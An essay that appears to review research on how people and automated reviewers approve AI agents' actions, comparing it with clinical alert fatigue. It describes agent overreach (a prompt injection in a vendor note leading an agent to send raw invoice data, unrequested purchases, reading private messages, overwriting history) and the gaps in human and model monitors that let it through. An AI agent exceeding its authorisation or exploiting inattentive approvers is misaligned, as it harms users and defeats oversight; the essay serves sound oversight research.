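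Doctors and people who supervise agents mostly give whichever response lets the work continue. A doctor who sees one of these alerts has already chosen a drug, so the quickest way to carry on is to override it. For someone supervising an agent, the quickest way is to approve. Repetition does not simply make people agree with computers, since doctors do not accept the alerts more often as they see more of them.

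According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alarms can make overriding alerts so habitual that clinicians miss the ones that matter. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on nurses' own accounts and compared different nurses at one point in time, so the number of alerts may not be the cause. Nurses on busy wards, for example, may receive more alerts and also have less time to read them.

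Many overrides are also correct. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a teaching hospital where doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Almost half of the alerts concerned the same combination of two types of blood thinner. A doctor who had overridden that warning many times without harm would have good reason to expect the next one to be unimportant too.

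*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. A high override rate therefore doesn't show that doctors have stopped paying attention.

*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. It recommends looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. By that standard, the falling detection rate in Anthropic's experiment is closer to evidence of fatigue than any overall override rate, although the fall was measured within a single session and the figures compared may come from different people.

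Doctors are less likely to go ahead with a prescription when an alert is harder to pass. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports results from a hospital with three levels of alert. Reminders stopped 1% of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings stopped 54.2%, and mandatory alerts stopped 96.9%. This supports the idea that people tend to choose the easiest response, but the hospital used reminders for some problems and stronger alerts for others, so doctors may also have been responding to how serious each problem was.

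## What makes approvers more selective?

Drivers can be selective when they see something the app has no data on, or have another route to compare with the one it suggests. They also have to choose only a few times per trip. Researchers have tried giving approvers these advantages, which they often lack. If the comparison with driving holds, approvers who get them should reject more bad proposals without rejecting many more good ones. If a change makes approvers reject more of both, it may only have made them more cautious.

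### Showing the earlier steps

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

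The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval prompt:

- a short description of the action;
- the exact details, such as the file and the recipient;
- those details, the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps in order;
- the same facts as the log, rearranged into a "Cumulative Consent Ledger".

The ledger quotes the user's restriction, highlights the relevant steps and gives the consequence in a sentence or two, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The person then judges whether that breaks the restriction. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about bad proposals, for 960 decisions in total.

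| Prompt | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers with the ledger were somewhat more cautious than those with the short description, but also much more selective. The gap between the two approval rates was 62 points with the ledger and 37 with the short description. Most of the improvement came from supplying the information, and the benefit of rearranging it into a ledger is uncertain. After adjustment for factors such as the type of task, people approved 7.9 points fewer bad proposals with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The ledger didn't help when a violation depended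 on a chain of several steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such proposals with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log.

This is good evidence that approvers, like drivers, reject bad proposals more often when they have the relevant facts. But a driver sees a closed gate at a glance, while people with the ledger took about twice as long as those with the short description.

The extra caution is also less worthwhile when bad proposals are rare. Suppose the same rates applied to 1,000 proposals, of which 20 were bad. People shown the ledger would refuse about six more bad proposals than people shown the short description, but they would also refuse about 57 more good ones and spend almost five more hours deciding. People who seldom saw a bad proposal would probably read less carefully, so the ledger might lead them to refuse fewer than six additional bad ones.

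The volunteers also saw only correct statements of the consequences. In a separate test, the software that produces these statements flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and lacked the evidence to judge six. The researchers haven't tested whether people would notice a wrong statement.

### Listing what the answer must satisfy

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried giving people an explicit standard for judging an agent's work. In one task, a web-browsing agent calculated how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six of 12 attempts, it couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three of the six users noticed.

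The researchers then designed a display that showed whether each of the task's requirements was met, contradicted or unknown, and listed the agent's assumptions. In their final experiment, 12 employees of a technology company judged answers with the new display and with the ordinary record of the agent's steps. Half of the answers were wrong.

With the new display, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting good answers that people had rejected with the ordinary record. People who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary record. But when they missed one, they rated their confidence higher with the new display,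 at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

One possible reason is that the new display relied on the agent's own account. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, people saw a green tick beside it. The ledger instead drew on a separate record of what the agent had done. The tasks also differed, and 12 people are too few to show why one display worked better.

In an earlier round, a participant said they checked more closely when the agent's method differed from their own, much as drivers compare a recommended route with their usual one. But several people accepted wrong answers because the method looked reasonable. One wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did". An agent can follow a sensible method and still misread a price, so a person who compares only the methods will miss the mistake.

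### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

Drivers who know an area often have a route in mind before they open the app. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether making people think first would keep them from accepting bad suggestions. The researchers showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

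When the AI was wrong, participants chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately, and 48% of the time with the three designs in which they decided first, waited for the suggestion, or clicked to see it. Deciding first had no significant advantage over waiting or clicking, so the experiment gives little reason to think that having their own answer caused the improvement, and a pause may work about as well.

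Overall accuracy in choosing the ingredient was almost the same with immediate suggestions (56%) as with the other designs (57%). With the other designs, participants did much better when the AI was wrong (27% correct instead of 8%), so they must have done worse when it was right. The published averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%. Correct suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, so this small drop in accuracy cancelled most of the gain on wrong suggestions.

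The balance would be worse if the AI made errors less often. If it were wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases and people behaved the same way, making them think first would produce about four more correct answers in those 20 cases and about 50 more mistakes in the other 980. That could still be worthwhile if accepting a bad suggestion did far more harm than rejecting a good one.

People may also resist such designs. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

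### Making mistakes easier to see

People accept fewer wrong answers when checking takes less effort, as the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues showed. But an explanation helps only if checking it is much easier than doing the task. Drawing the AI's route on the maze made no clear difference in small and medium-sized mazes, which people could solve fairly easily themselves. In the largest mazes, 50 squares per side, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. The gain in accuracy suggests they had become more selective, since general suspicion would have led them to reject correct answers too. Describing the route in words did no better than giving no explanation.

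The drawn routes had an advantage that real explanations may lack, because every wrong route visibly passed through a wall.

In the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants often missed hidden errors but readily noticed a problem when the code failed automatic checks. The researchers also interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One had become more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, which the user said "snapped me out of it". A failed check can alert a programmer as a flooded street alerts a driver, but only if somebody has written a check that covers the fault.

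Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval prompts make the consequences of an action clearer and show whether it can be undone. Approvers would then not have to work these out from a command.

### Fewer requests and rules set in advance

If people approve too freely because they get too many requests, fewer requests should make them more selective. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of supervising an agent. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, oversaw the agent through a simulated day of errands such as sorting email and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the errands, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages.

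One group decided whether to approve each action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each category, they chose whether the agent could act automatically, had to ask first or was forbidden to act.

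| | Approving every action | Automated screening | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups. After correction for multiple comparisons, blocking differed reliably only between user-written rules and approving every action.

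The model referred all seven cases of overreach to the participant, so the 53.9% reflects people's own refusals. Seven of the ten prompts these participants saw were for overreach, compared with seven of 18 when people had to approve every action. Yan had also told them that the assistant would ask when it was unsure. So they had fewer requests to consider and more reason to suspect each one, but they refused no more overreach than people who saw every action.

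This doesn't rule out a benefit over longer periods. Participants spent only about two minutes on their decisions, whereas the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment caught the fewest dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts.

### Why the rules blocked so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they put off those decisions until the agent was about to act. Of the 245 cases of overreach, the rules blocked 31, allowed 15 and sent 199 to participants as prompts. Participants approved 133 of those 199, or 66.8%.

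People who strongly objected to a kind of action could choose "never", so those who chose "ask" may have been more lenient to begin with. But this can't explain the low overall rate, because the 39.6% includes everything that "never" blocked. Before the simulated day, participants also said there were kinds of action the assistant should never take on its own, and they later approved 24 of 56 actions of those kinds.

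Yan's data don't show why the people who wrote rules were so lenient. Writing rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, since they reported about as much control as the other groups despite blocking less. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, but the gap in blocking was similar among those recruited before then.

Choosing "ask" was understandable when a category covered both useful and unwanted actions. For example, a ban on spending would have stopped the agent from booking the ride as well as buying an airport lounge pass. The "never" rules that participants wrote blocked 11 necessary actions. For private information, "never" would have stopped only overreach, but 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance that the agent would have no good reason to read anything private.

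The refusals varied a good deal between actions:

| Share who refused when asked | Approving every action | Automated screening | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 12% | 16% | 0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 65% | 50% | 39% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 65% | 64% | 41% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 65% | 59% | 35% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 79% | 70% | 52% |
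| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 68% | 61% | 39% |
| Read private messages | 65% | 57% | 26% |

In Yan's experiment, participants who were asked to approve every action refused 68% of the overreach. This excludes an unrequested call to the airport, which did little harm and which few people refused. The professional testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of what would happen and knew what the user had asked for, so they could compare the two. This may also partly explain why Claude Code's users reject far more plans than single requests. But overreach was also common in Yan's experiment, and participants saw at most 18 prompts, so we can't attribute the difference to plain wording alone.

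### Choosing when to ask

An agent could also ask for approval at a few well-chosen points instead of after every step or only at the end. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing those points. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one error spoils everything after it, the chance that *n* steps are all correct is *p*ⁿ. For a shopping task with eight steps and a success rate of 87.5% per step, the chance that all eight are correct is 34%, and the chance that the first four are correct is 59%. A user who checks after the fourth step and finds a problem has at most four steps to search and redo.

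The method estimates how long it takes to confirm the work, find an error and redo the affected steps. It then works backwards from the final step to find the schedule of checks with the shortest expected time. In an experiment with 48 people, this schedule reduced the average time per task from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred it. The extra checks reduced task time by about 29% when the error came early but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

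Zhou and colleagues measured time and preference, so their results don't show whether people accepted fewer bad actions. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to look for one. Each check took 38% less time than a check at the end, because people had fewer steps to review. That should make people more willing to check, but they would have less reason to check a more reliable agent.

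A better schedule may also change what people see without improving their judgement. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer, in which the method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

### Letting a model judge the actions

Anthropic explains that the automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode does a quick first check, then reasons about any action it has flagged. It compares the action with a list of forbidden behaviour, such as mass deletion or sending internal data to outsiders, then considers any exceptions and what the user authorised. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

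The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier steps. Anthropic removes the explanations to keep the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision, and removes the results because they may contain hidden instructions. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer did worse on a set of real cases of overreach. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well as the explanations and results, the reviewer missed the fewest bad actions but blocked some actions that users had plainly requested. The ledger experiment likewise suggests that a reviewer needs to see what the user asked for. But the people in that experiment also benefited from seeing earlier steps, so people and models may need different information.

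The reviewer missed 17% of overreach cases, but the sample had only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, asking an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's history.

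Anthropic initially wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action by hand. Its later experiment with professional testers suggests that few people are that careful.

Asking a person to confirm the reviewer's decisions could even make things worse. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are bad. The reviewer would block about 16 or 17 of the bad ones and, at its published rate of 0.4%, about four good ones. If it referred these to a person who refused bad proposals as often as Yan's participants did after automated screening, that person would approve seven or eight of the bad ones. They might also approve the four good ones, but they would not see the three or four bad proposals that the reviewer missed.
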